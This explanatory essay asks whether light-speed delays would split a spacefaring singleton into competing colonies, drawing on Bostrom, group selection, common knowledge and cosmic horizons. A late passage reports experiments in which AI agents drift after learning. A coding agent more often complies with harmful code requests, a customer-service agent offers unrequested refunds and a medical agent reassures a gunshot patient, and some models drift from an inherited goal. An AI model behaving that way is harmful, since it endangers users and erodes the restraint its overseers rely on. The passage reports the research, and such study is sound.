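# Light-speed delays and the fragmentation of a spacefaring singleton into rival colonies

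## What a singleton is, and why competition between groups matters to it

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level and no competitor outside it. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it to discuss where intelligent life that began on Earth might end up. Some writers, drawing on philosophy, economics and evolutionary biology, argue that a singleton could not stay unified once it spread between the stars. Messages between stars take years or longer, so each colony (a settlement at another star or galaxy, whether people or machines live in it) would have to run its own affairs. The colonies may then come to want different things and compete as separate groups.

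### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that the agency at the top of a singleton can stop any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control the main features of its territory, including taxes and the division of land.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, if nobody else were strong enough to thwart its plans. Two of Bostrom's examples have no ruler. In one, all advanced cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values, and the "agency" consists of those values and everyone who holds them. In the other, a moral code requires its followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough people follow the code and can check on one another, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code may become universal. The code counts as a singleton if its rules are extensive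 enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole society.

A singleton need not be uniform. In a 1998 mailing-list post, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom wrote that the idea did not imply a single mind and had more to do with global efficiency. The economist Robin Hanson modelled a competitive race to colonize space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), and Bostrom thought such a race incompatible with a singleton because it would waste resources on a global scale. All singletons can solve coordination problems of this kind, but one might otherwise leave its inhabitants almost entirely alone and enforce only a few background conditions. A colony with its own laws, customs and aims can therefore remain part of a singleton until it can threaten the agency at the top, or defy it on something important and get away with it.

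Whether a government is a singleton also depends on its neighbours. Bostrom writes that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. But the universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another. A government could therefore stop being a singleton without changing itself, if a colony it founded became independent.

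Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He suggests that it might then be stable forever, if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenger. The fragmentation argument challenges this second claim, because surveillance of a colony ten light-years away shows what the colony was doing ten years ago, and an order sent in reply takes ten more years to arrive.

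### Selection between groups

Whether there is one group at the top or several matters because of between-group selection, the process by which traits spread when groups that have them grow or reproduce more than other groups. This process can favour a trait even when it becomes less common within every group.

*Unto Others* (1998), by the biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober, gives a small numerical example, and Gildenhuys (2003) reprints the figures in *The Evolution of Altruism*. A slightly simpler version has two colonies of 100 members each. In colony A, 80 members cooperate and 20 defect; in colony B, 20 cooperate and 80 defect. Cooperating leaves the cooperator with one fewer descendant but benefits everyone in its colony. If *p* is the colony's share of cooperators, each defector leaves 10 + 5*p* descendants and each cooperator leaves 9 + 5*p*. Descendants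 behave as their parents did.

| Group | Cooperators at the start | Descendants per cooperator | Descendants per defector | Population one generation later | Cooperators one generation later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colony A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 13 | 14 | 1,320 | 1,040 (78.8%) |
| Colony B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 | 11 | 1,080 | 200 (18.5%) |
| A and B counted together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 12.4 on average | 11.6 on average | 2,400 | 1,240 (51.7%) |
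| One merged group | 100 of 200 (50%) | 11.5 | 12.5 | 2,400 | 1,150 (47.9%) |

Cooperators do worse than their neighbours in both colonies. They still do better on average, because most of them live in the colony where everybody does well. Put the same 200 individuals into one group and the advantage disappears: everyone now enjoys the same benefits, only the cooperators pay for them, and their share falls. (Sober and Wilson spread each cooperator's benefit over the other 99 members, so that nobody gains from his own good deed. This hardly changes the result, an overall rise from 50% to 51.6%.)

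The effect does not last if the two colonies stay isolated. Under the same rule, the overall share of cooperators rises for eight generations to about 59%, then declines because defectors are slowly taking over colony A as well. In Sober and Wilson's model, the groups therefore dissolve after each round, and their members mix and form new groups with uneven shares of cooperators. For space colonies, the nearest equivalent would presumably be small parties that differ from one another founding new colonies.

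Gildenhuys denies that a separate "force" of group selection is at work here. The calculation uses only the fitness of cooperators and defectors in each colony, not the fitness of the colony as a whole, and cooperators gain because most of them live among other cooperators. The dispute is about causes, and both sides get the same numbers. The conditions for the result matter more to the fate of a singleton. Groups must differ in their mix of cooperators and defectors, and they must keep most of the benefits of cooperation to themselves. Colonies light-years apart could well meet both conditions.

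### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control evolution

The traits that help a group grow need not be ones anybody would choose. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the rise of agriculture as an example. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win when the two fought over territory. After some thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

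Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two such futures. In one, human minds that run as software hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until nobody in a rich and sophisticated economy is conscious. In the other, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except work, since play, art and friendship no longer help anyone to compete. Bostrom calls agents who keep both consciousness and these pursuits "eudaemonic", and asks how they could survive against rivals who are more efficient because they have given them up.

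Stopping the efficient types from ever arising seems hopeless to Bostrom, partly because some people alive today would already choose that path. The remaining option is to change the incentives, for instance by taxing the outsourcing of thought and subsidising eudaemonic minds. A country could do this within its borders, but the policy would make it less productive than it could be, and then, in Bostrom's words, "evolutionary selection would simply reemerge at a higher level", among countries. Suppose that two powers start with equal wealth, and one grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 1.5% because it protects leisure. After a thousand years, the second has less than a hundredth of the first one's wealth. A government that foresees this has a reason to drop the policy early, so the policy may not last that long.

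A singleton has no outside competitors, so selection between groups cannot work against it for using resources in ways that give no competitive advantage. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution.

"Only" may be too strong. Assadi lists three things that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. The second hardly conflicts with Bostrom's view, since he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a kind of singleton. The third is a real alternative, because a power that nobody can conquer may live as it likes, however poor it becomes next to its neighbours. But it would probably lose the race for unclaimed territory. Bostrom distinguishes two senses of being outcompeted, dying out and holding an ever smaller share of the world's resources. He regards the shrinking share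 as a disaster too, because of everything the lost resources could have been used for. A strong defence protects a power from dying out much better than it protects its share of resources.

According to this argument, a singleton can restrain evolution only because there is no higher level of competition, and every colony that becomes independent helps to create one. In a footnote to the 2004 paper, Bostrom asks how a singleton could enforce its laws over cosmic distances for millions of years without falling apart. He judges this to be "at root a technical problem", which the singleton might solve by sending out only colonists with a built-in desire to obey its basic laws.

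### What a singleton loses

When groups compete, those whose members work well together tend to grow at the expense of the others. A single group at the top has no rivals, so it escapes this pressure, but defectors inside it gain, as the last row of the table shows.

Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, apply this reasoning to present-day humanity. They propose that the large-scale habits and institutions by which societies manage their surroundings, from cooperative hunting to irrigation and national environmental law, evolved through competition between groups, and that this competition also favoured larger groups and heavier use of the environment. Looking after a whole planet would probably take cultural traits on a global scale, but complex traits of this kind arise among a population of competing systems, and there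 is only one Earth. They estimate that humanity lacks the population structure to evolve such traits, and they expect rivalry among smaller groups to work against them. Their subject is the environment, and their theory is a hypothesis about a very long stretch of history, but any singleton that relies on evolution to keep it in good order would face the same difficulty of adapting as a population of one.

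Two less formal essays go further. In *What Got Us Here Won't Get Us There*, Fabiano and Caleiro argue that smaller groups keep forming inside any global one. If favouritism is banned but families are left alone, people favour their families. If everyone is equally likely to cooperate with everyone else, chance still produces pairs who do each other favours. If lasting favours are banned too, people gather around good leaders. Fabiano and Caleiro also claim that a group with no hostility to outsiders always loses to a hostile one. This seems overstated, since tolerant groups should find it easier to merge into one very large alliance, as a reader replied beneath the essay. Robin Hanson's essay *Our eight great contests* attributes the fall of empires to a similar weakness. Victory in war enlarged the region in which people traded, which paid for more victories, but inside a big empire little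 remained to eliminate bad norms, so norms decayed. Hanson thinks today's global elite culture is drifting in the same way. His account is a broad reading of history, with little evidence for any particular empire.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom concedes that a bad singleton would lack the outside checks that act on one state among many. If such a state stagnates, its competitors may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and better ideas may arrive from abroad. A good singleton might, however, deliberately keep a variety of societies within it as insurance.

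How much this loss matters depends on what the singleton can use to replace competition between groups. If a tax or a police force in the merged group of 200 reduces each defector's descendants by two, defectors leave 10.5 each and cooperators 11.5. The share of cooperators then rises from 50% to 52.3% without any rival group. The population grows to only 2,200 instead of 2,400, but this sacrifice is temporary because a colony made up entirely of cooperators would grow faster than any other. Competition between groups can therefore reward policing cheats, but it cannot reward protecting leisure or consciousness if these give no competitive advantage, which is the case that worries Bostrom. A singleton that broke up into rivals might regain the incentive for its members to cooperate but lose the freedom to protect things that don't help it compete.

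### The fragmentation argument, step by step

Applied to a singleton that has settled other stars, the argument runs as follows:

1. Delay forces autonomy. Colonies cannot wait years or centuries for instructions, so they must decide for themselves.
2. Autonomy permits divergence. Colonies that decide for themselves can come to differ in their aims, their institutions or their habits of expansion.
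3. Divergent colonies reproduce at different rates, or want the same resources.
4. Therefore competition between groups returns, and with it the higher level of selection that the singleton had abolished.

Each step of this argument can fail. The first is weak if the colony carries a faithful copy of whatever makes the decisions at home, or if the founders foresaw the cases that matter. Some autonomy wouldn't end the singleton anyway, because Bostrom's definition allows a lot of variety.

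The second step is only that colonies *can* diverge. *Far coordination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a colony might consult simulations of its parent civilization instead of sending messages, and that the two might reconnect every million years or so to investigate any surprising differences. The essay treats this as feasible between stars but much harder between galaxies.

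The third step involves both selection and conflict over resources, which need different answers. Colonies might differ only in ways that don't affect how fast they spread, in which case selection would not favor any of them. But colonies can clash over resources without having different values. Two colonies that each want the next star system for their own citizens have the same kind of goal but conflicting interests. Keeping everyone's values fixed would not remove this conflict unless, under those values, it didn't matter who got the star system.

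The conclusion may not follow if a local authority can enforce common rules. It also may not follow if colonies end up too far apart to affect one another, since each could then be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. Defence dominance, where holding a star system takes far fewer resources than conquering it, would remove the threat of conquest but not the race for unclaimed systems.

An argument with four doubtful steps may be weak for any one colony, but a large civilization would have many colonies where it could prove right. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) argues that the chance of a galaxy-destroying catastrophe adds up across many independent actors, unless a very widespread and effective system of government holds it down. The same reasoning applies to secession. If each of ten thousand colonies has an independent one-in-a-thousand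 chance of breaking away, the chance that all of them stay loyal is about one in 22,000. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, because colonies built to one design might all stay loyal or all secede.

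## How far one agent can act as one when messages travel at light speed

The fragmentation argument starts from the claim that delay forces colonies to decide for themselves. The strength of this claim depends on how long a colony would wait for an answer. Nothing travels faster than light, so the round-trip delay (the least time between sending a message and receiving the answer) is twice the distance divided by the speed of light. The last column of the table shows how long this delay would seem to a mind running a thousand times faster than a human one, as a mind on a computer might.

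| Path | One-way distance | Round-trip delay | The same delay at 1,000 times human speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To the opposite side of the Earth | 20,000 km | 0.13 seconds | about 2 minutes |
| Earth to Mars | 4 to 24 light-minutes | 8 to 48 minutes | 6 to 33 days |
| Earth to the Voyager 1 probe | 1 light-day | 2 days | 5.5 years |
| Sun to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.25 light-years | 8.5 years | 8,500 years |
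| Across the Milky Way | about 100,000 light-years | 200,000 years | 200 million years |
| Milky Way to the Andromeda galaxy | about 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 5 billion years |

The Mars distances come from The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*, an essay on how settlements in the solar system might govern themselves. Engineers already work with the two-day delay in the third row. Voyager 1 passed one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026, four days after it stopped sending data. Any test of the fault would take at least two days to show a result, according to Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026). In October the probe had lost contact for about 48 hours and restored it without help. Even a machine from the 1970s therefore has to handle some faults without help from Earth, though it has no aims of its own and cannot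 rebel.

### Delay and the speed of thought

A delay matters if a lot can happen before a reply arrives. A colony that faces one irreversible decision each century could consult a capital 4.25 light-years away about every one, but it would have to handle a fire on its own, because a reply would take at least 8.5 years.

A civilization of minds that run a thousand times faster than humans would have trouble acting as one agent long before it reached another star. Even on Earth, a reply from the far side of the planet would take two subjective minutes, and Mars would be about as remote as America was from Europe in the age of sail. An exchange with the nearest star would last 8,500 subjective years, which is longer than recorded human history, and whole political systems could come and go before the reply arrived.

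Conversely, thinking more slowly would make the delays seem shorter. If everyone ran at a thousandth of human speed, an exchange with Proxima Centauri would seem to take three days, and one across the Milky Way 200 years. A singleton could in principle hold itself together this way. It would need fast automatic systems for emergencies, because fires and solar flares would still happen at their usual speed. It would also need everyone to comply, since a colony that secretly kept to human speed would get a thousand years of thinking done for each year its neighbours experienced.

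A longer subjective delay gives a colony more opportunity for value drift (an unintended change in its ultimate aims), but it does not determine how much drift will occur. A mind with very stable aims could wait 8,500 subjective years for a message and still want what it wanted at the start.

### What delay prevents and what it leaves possible

Suppose a colony ten light-years from the capital starts to build warships. The capital finds out ten years later. If it immediately sends a fleet at half the speed of light, the fleet takes another 20 years to arrive, so the colony has 30 years to prepare. An industry that doubles every three years would grow about a thousandfold in that time. An order from the capital would arrive sooner than a fleet, but it would work only if somebody at the colony were willing and able to carry it out.

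The two sides also cannot really deliberate over joint decisions, because each objection and its answer take 20 years. The capital cannot know the present state of its territory either. Reports from far colonies are older than those from near ones, so the combined picture may not match the territory as it stood at any single time. To divide something among the colonies according to population, the capital would have to choose a past date and wait until the figures for that date had arrived from every colony.

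Standing instructions of the form "if this happens, do that" still work for events the founders foresaw, but they have to survive the journey. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), an essay on sending probes to other galaxies, lists as a separate requirement that a probe keep enough information and alignment to go on following its original instructions. It then sets this requirement aside to concentrate on the physics.

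Law-making also remains possible, but it is slow. If a capital's farthest colony is 50 light-years away, a proposal takes 50 years to reach it, the colony's vote takes 50 years to return, and the result takes another 50 years to go out. If the law names a starting date at least 150 years after the proposal, every colony can begin to apply it on the same date. For a capital at the centre of the Milky Way with colonies out to its edge, the procedure takes about 150,000 years. The procedure might suit a constitution, but it would be too slow for setting a tax rate.

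Shared records are easier to maintain. If every colony broadcasts its records and deletes nothing, all of them eventually hold the same archive, except for the most recent entries. An essay in The Space Review predicts "integration without a single center" through similar means, such as common technical standards and trusted archives, with enough authority in each settlement to handle emergencies. It gives little evidence beyond historical comparisons, such as the Hanseatic League, a network of merchant cities that shared trade and protection without an emperor.

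Such a civilization might not count as a singleton, since a legislature whose procedure takes 150 years cannot stop a challenger by passing laws. The capital would need a local agent who acts as it would have acted, or colonies that don't want to challenge it.

### Common knowledge

A theorem from computer science seems at first to rule out the singleton. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) studies what separate processors can know and do by exchanging messages. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

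Their main example is an older puzzle about two generals on opposite hilltops. They win if they attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have made no plans and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. General A sends the message "attack at dawn". He does not know whether it arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A must acknowledge that, and so on.

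No number of acknowledgements can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose that under some plan neither general ever attacks alone, and both attack after a certain number of delivered messages. The general who sent the last message doesn't know whether it arrived, so he would also have attacked if the enemy had caught the messenger. The other general would then have to attack without having received that message. The message was unnecessary, and the plan works with one fewer. Repeating the argument removes every message, but B would then never have heard of an attack, so no such plan can exist.

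Halpern and Moses prove a general version. Suppose that messages may always fail to arrive, and that a party who hears nothing can never rule out that all its own messages were lost. Then a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would also have been common knowledge had no message arrived, so communication creates no new common knowledge. They also show that whenever the generals attack under a correct plan, the attack is common knowledge. Together, these results mean that under such a plan the generals never attack.

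Two colonies might each want to scrap their weapons on the same day, but only if each can be certain that the other will do so. If messages between them can go missing, they can never arrange this by exchanging messages.

The theorem implies much less about singletons than it may appear to, because common knowledge is blocked by uncertainty about when messages arrive, not by long delays. If every message were certain to arrive after exactly ten years, the fact that it was sent would become common knowledge on arrival. Even over short distances, a tiny uncertainty is enough to prevent this. Halpern and Moses describe two machines whose messages always arrive, either instantly or after a short fixed delay. Unless the message gives its sending time on a clock that both machines share, each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another such delay, so they never attain common knowledge,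 which requires infinitely many levels. The theorem also applies to governments on Earth, which still manage to govern, so it can't be what distinguishes an interstellar government from a planetary one.

Nor does the theorem apply to what the colonists settled before they left. Information that all members of a system have from the start can be common knowledge without any messages. A rule that every colony will hold a census on the thousandth anniversary of the first launch needs only a calendar. (Clocks that have travelled at different speeds will disagree, but colonists can correct for this.)

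Most cooperation also doesn't require certainty. Suppose each message has an independent one-in-ten chance of being lost. Colony A sends six copies of a message naming a date for disarmament, then disarms on that date without waiting for a reply. Colony B disarms if at least one copy arrives. The chance that A disarms alone is one in a million. Halpern and Moses discuss several weaker kinds of group knowledge. In one, everyone learns a fact eventually, and in another, everyone knows it by the time their own clock shows a given reading. These are enough for many practical purposes, though some of them require messages to arrive eventually.

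Both generals in the puzzle want to attack and will follow the plan. The fragmentation argument is mostly about a different problem, in which colonies are like a general who would rather let the other fight alone.

### Colonies that can never report home

In the standard cosmological model, the expansion of space between distant galaxies is accelerating, so a message sent now can never reach anything beyond a certain distance, called the causal horizon. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts this distance at 16.5 billion light-years. He calls the region within it the affectable universe and calculates that it holds less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can currently observe.

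Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out how light-speed delays limit communication within a civilization that spreads between galaxies. The calculation is simple if one measures distance on a grid that stretches with the universe, so that each galaxy keeps roughly the same position. On this grid, light that sets out now can cover at most *R*ₘₐₓ, about 16.6 billion light-years, in all of future time. Light that sets out later can cover only *R*ₘₐₓ minus the grid distance light could have covered in the meantime.

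Let *v* be the net speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light, with stops included. While the settlers travel a distance *R*, light could have travelled *R*/*v*, so the journey uses up *R*/*v* of the budget. Each later signal between the colony and the home galaxy, in either direction, uses up another *R*. If *R*ₙ is the greatest distance at which a colony can exchange *n* one-way signals with home after its founding, then

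*R*ₙ/*v* + *nR*ₙ = *R*ₘₐₓ, and so *R*ₙ = *vR*ₘₐₓ/(1 + *vn*).

With no signals (*n* = 0), the distance is *vR*ₘₐₓ, the final edge of the civilization. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of the final volume that can exchange *n* signals is (*R*ₙ/*R*₀)³, or 1/(1 + *vn*)³.

At half the speed of light the final edge lies 8.3 billion light-years away. Colonies within 5.5 billion light-years can get one signal home, and they fill 1/1.5³ of the volume, or about 30%. To receive a reply as well, a colony must lie within 4.15 billion light-years, which leaves 1/2³, or 12.5%. The other 70% of the volume can never tell the home galaxy that anyone arrived. Other speeds give these results:

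| Net speed of expansion | Final radius (billion light-years) | Share that can signal home | Share that can also get a reply | Share that can exchange ten signals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1*c* | 1.7 | 75% | 58% | 12.5% |
| 0.26*c* | 4.3 | 50% | 28% | 2.1% |
| 0.5*c* | 8.3 | 30% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| Close to *c* | 16.6 | 12.5% | 3.7% | 0.08% |

Olson points out that if a civilization expands faster than 0.26*c*, colonies in most of the volume it finally reaches can never send a signal home. As the expansion speed approaches that of light, the share of the volume cut off in this way approaches 7/8.

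These are shares of different totals. The region that can signal home grows with expansion speed, from a radius of 1.5 billion light-years at 0.1*c* to 8.3 billion near the speed of light. Faster expansion preserves all the contact a singleton would have had with slower expansion, and adds territory beyond the reach of contact. A singleton that disliked this could stop its settlers at *R*₁.

The formula counts signals sent after a colony's founding, but the home galaxy can also send messages while the ships are still travelling, and the messages will overtake them. At an expansion speed of 0.5*c*, it could keep sending instructions to even the farthest future colonies for roughly 12 billion years, until half the budget had gone. Most of those colonies could never get a signal back, so no one in the home galaxy would learn whether they obeyed. They would also be no danger to the home galaxy,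 because a warship cannot travel faster than a signal.

Colonies could still endanger one another after losing touch with their origin. A colony nine-tenths of the way to the final edge begins with a tenth of the budget left, or 1.66 billion light-years. That is enough for about 277 signals to a neighbour six million light-years away, so groups of neighbouring colonies could cooperate or quarrel for a very long time.

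NGC 300, the nearest galaxy not gravitationally bound to ours, is about six million light-years from the Milky Way. Olson puts the number of one-way signals that could be exchanged with it at about 2,770, or some 1,385 questions with their answers. About half of these exchanges would have to take place in the first 12 billion years, and because the universe is expanding, the last few would each take billions of years.

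Cosmic expansion does not limit how long the parts of a gravitationally bound system can exchange messages. Ord compares two bound galaxies to weights on a stretching rubber sheet, joined by a spring strong enough to keep them at the same distance. The Milky Way is bound to the 54 other members of the Local Group, including Andromeda. In about 150 billion years, light will no longer be able to cross from the Local Group to its nearest neighbouring group. That is enough time for 30,000 exchanges with Andromeda at its present distance, and they could continue afterwards. The largest bound systems are clusters of galaxies with a radius of about 10 million light-years. Round-trip delays from edge to edge would be up to 40 million years, but they would not grow.

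The horizon is therefore a problem only for a singleton that wants to spread beyond its own group of galaxies. The horizon also depends on the standard cosmological model. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model, and that these limits might not apply if the universe's expansion did not keep accelerating.

### Whether distance rules out a single culture

The astronomers Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* that unity would fail at much shorter range, because the distances between stars rule out a single interstellar culture. In their view, a culture arises from coordination and collective action, which become harder when messages are slow and nobody is near enough to use force. The European powers' overseas colonies developed their own cultures, and some stayed in line only because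 the home country paid for expensive military expeditions. Wright and colleagues consider coordination impossible once signals take a large part of a lifetime, or much longer than cultures take to change. They write that an "interstellar Napoleon" could not hope to rule colonies farther away than "one light-lifetime", the distance light travels during his life.

They expect a species that has settled many stars to form what they call a supercivilization, many separate civilizations that resemble one another only because of their common origin. They compare it to the first human ancestors to leave Africa, whose tribes spread over an area too large for anyone to cross on foot in a lifetime.

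This argument measures delays against a human lifetime. Light travels 80 light-years in a human life of 80 years, and several thousand stars lie within that distance of the Sun, so even a human ruler could send orders to a fair number of colonies and hear back from the nearer ones. A ruler who lived for a million years could exchange messages with the whole Milky Way several times. But if a mind ran a thousand times faster than a human one and lived for 80 subjective years, light would travel less than a tenth of a light-year in its lifetime. It could not rule even the nearest star, because its orders would not arrive before it died.

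The argument also assumes that cultures change at a human pace. Human cultures change partly because people die and their children learn imperfectly from them. A colony of long-lived machines, or of exact copies of one mind, might change much more slowly. Wright and colleagues offer no evidence about such minds. They didn't need to, because they were arguing against explanations for the apparent absence of aliens that require every colony of a species to behave alike forever. A modest amount of variety is enough to refute those explanations, but not enough to break up a singleton.

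Their paper also describes a difficulty that does not depend on lifespan. Stars move relative to one another at around a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, or about ten light-years in 100,000 years, so the members of a federation of neighbouring stars would gradually scatter among stars outside it. The drift is slow enough that the federation could plan for it, for instance by transferring distant members to the federations they had drifted into, but only if the federations got on well.

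Haqq-Misra (2023) makes a more modest claim in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, which examines how existing law would apply to missions to other stars. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no state may claim territory in space, but each keeps jurisdiction over the objects and people it launches. A state must also give private missions "authorization and continuing supervision". Authorizing a starship is straightforward because it happens before launch, but it is much less clear what continuing supervision would mean when every report is years old. It is also unclear how one state could inspect another's equipment at a distant star, as the treaty in principle allows. Haqq-Misra concludes that the delay may inevitably require "some degree of autonomy for decision-making".

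That supports only the first step of the fragmentation argument. An eighteenth-century naval captain made decisions for months without consulting anyone and still remained an officer of the navy. Haqq-Misra does not claim that the crews of interstellar missions would develop different values or declare independence. He also expects today's states to refuse to give up sovereignty to a new interstellar authority, but that is a reason to doubt that a singleton will form, not a reason to think that an existing one would break up.

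Colonies can keep a common purpose after losing central command. A supercivilization whose colonies shared basic values could come close to being a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even without a ruler. Still, two colonies with identical aims might each send settlers to the same empty star because neither heard of the other's plan in time, and one expedition would be wasted. A rule set before departure, such as giving each star to the nearest colony, would prevent most of this waste for as long as both colonies followed it.

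## How separated colonies could come to want different things

Delay forces a colony to make its own decisions, but it does not explain why the colony would decide differently from its founders. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection in *Re: correction Fermi 2* (2001), a post to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in the far future of technology. Robert Bradbury had suggested there that advanced civilizations disapprove of colonization because colonies are likely to become competitors. Yudkowsky suspected that Bradbury was assuming minds in general would fight as human tribes do. He saw no reason why slow messages should split a mind into hostile parts, or why longer delays should split it further. Even if small differences in goals did build up, he expected the parts to benefit one another on balance.

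Yudkowsky then worked out what would have to be true for Bradbury's point to keep every superintelligence at home. There could be no way around the speed of light. The parent mind would have to expect a distant offspring to become so different that it would rather have none. It could have no safe substitute, such as a probe that dealt with alien civilizations without thinking independently. Breakaway parts would have to keep splitting, so that one might lead to exponentially many. Matter and energy could not be scarce, presumably because a parent short of resources might put up with a slightly disloyal colony. All of this would have to hold for virtually every possible mind, and Yudkowsky doubted that it did.

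The fragmentation argument requires much weaker assumptions. It concerns only singletons that found colonies, and a few hostile colonies among thousands might be enough to end a singleton. But Yudkowsky's basic question still needs an answer, because two copies of a program that receive the same inputs will always give the same outputs, at any distance. Something other than delay must therefore cause the colonies to diverge, although delay makes the divergence harder to correct.

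### Conflict without a change of values

Colonies with the same kind of goal can still have conflicting interests, even if they are perfect copies. Suppose an agent wants to control as many stars as possible and sends a perfect copy of itself to another star. Both agents have the goal "that I control as many stars as possible", but "I" refers to a different agent for each. If there are 100 unclaimed stars between them, each wants all 100 for itself. Accurate copying does not prevent this conflict, because the copied goal causes it.

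Copies with an impartial goal, such as having flourishing inhabitants around as many stars as possible, avoid this clash. They might still disagree about the best plan, because each has outdated knowledge of the other's surroundings, but they could settle this by exchanging information.

The star-collectors have a conflict of interest without any value drift. The two problems can look alike from outside because either may lead to a quarrel over a star system. Comparing each colony's goals with the founders' original goals would reveal drift, but it would show no change in the two star-collecting copies. Yudkowsky's post allows for a mild version of this conflict, in which a child mind might keep cooperating with its parent but still demand a share of a resource that is unique in the universe.

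Human colonists would probably begin with some conflict of interest, because most people care more about their own children and neighbours than about strangers. A singleton made of impartial machines might begin with none, in which case conflict could arise only if its colonies later changed.

### Copying errors, learning and growth

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom distinguishes random mutation from the effects of growth and learning. He thinks an advanced civilization could prevent almost all random mutation. Error-correcting codes could make copying mistakes negligible, and a copy of a software mind could be checked against the original several times before anyone switched it on. Engineers could also encrypt the control system of a self-replicating machine so that nearly any random change would destroy the machine instead of altering its behaviour.

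Bostrom is much less confident about preventing changes that come from a mind's normal operation rather than from copying errors. Minds that share and recombine mental modules may behave in ways that nobody predicted from the modules alone. Someone who gains a new ability, or greatly improves an old one, may use it in unexpected ways. People also change as they grow up and pick up ideas from others. Bostrom suspects that the only way to rule out such changes might be a completely static society, with no experiments, enhancement or social reorganization, which he regards as undesirable in itself.

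If one in a thousand descendants abandons the founders' values in each generation and none returns to them, only about 37% will still hold those values after 1,000 generations. Bostrom points out that to offset these losses, at least as many descendants would have to return to the founders' values as abandon them.

Recent experiments on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) show that learning can change behaviour in unintended ways. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent complete three rounds of software repairs and write down the strategies that worked. When the agent was given these strategies, with no change to the underlying model, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

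Shao and colleagues also gave agents records of past cases in which some kinds of response had earned good feedback. A customer-service agent began to offer unrequested refunds. A medical agent reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Other models trained themselves on coding problems they had made up, and became less safe over 200 training steps. Nobody was attacking these systems or trying to corrupt them, but nothing in the learning process protected their earlier restraint either. The results therefore show that learning for one purpose can weaken another, not that it must. A colony that judged its administrators mainly by how fast they expanded industry could have the same problem.

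### The same goal in new situations

A colony may keep the wording of its goal and still apply it in a way its founders would reject. Suppose the founders of two colonies tell them to protect life and spread it. Each colony finds microbes on the only planet it can settle. One sterilizes its planet to make room for people, and the other stays in orbit to leave the microbes alone. Both can cite the founders' instructions, and comparing their stored copies of those instructions would reveal no difference.

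A small experiment shows the same kind of ambiguity. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, asked AI models to maximize profits in a simulated stock market, starting with a portfolio inherited from a weaker model that had drifted towards low-emission stocks. Some put new money into profitable stocks but kept the inherited ones. When the instructions stated that the whole budget, including stocks already held, had to serve the goal, one model, GPT-5-mini, went from following the goal imperfectly to following it consistently. Most of the others improved slightly or not at all. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models that fell short were uncertain about the goal or had interpreted it to suit their existing preferences.

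Founders can clear up a simple ambiguity in a sentence if they think of it, but interstellar colonies would meet situations that nobody had thought of, often with no time to send a question home and wait for the reply.

### Founders who are not typical

Colonies may also differ from the beginning. If opinion at home is evenly divided on some question, a party of 100 colonists chosen at random will typically differ from an even split by about five percentage points. In a party of 10,000, the typical difference is half a point. The anthropologist Cameron Smith (2014), in *Human Universals and Cultural Evolution on Interstellar Voyages*, recommends large parties for other reasons. Genetically healthy populations of mammals rarely fall below about 5,000, and he would double or triple the number of colonists in case of a plague.

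If colonists are volunteers, even a large group can have different preferences from the people who stay home. Suppose that 1% of people at home want independence from the singleton, and that they are 20 times as likely as anyone else to volunteer for a distant colony. They will then make up about 17% of the volunteers, however many ships leave. Even perfect protection against later mutations would not prevent this, because the colonists would bring the unwanted preferences with them. A singleton could select its colonists, or send machines built to one design, but only if it knows which traits to look for.

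### Adapting to a new place

A colony's surroundings may reward habits that its founders would have discouraged. Smith observes that how people get their food strongly influences the rest of their culture. Foragers usually have few differences of rank, for example, while farming peoples commonly have many.

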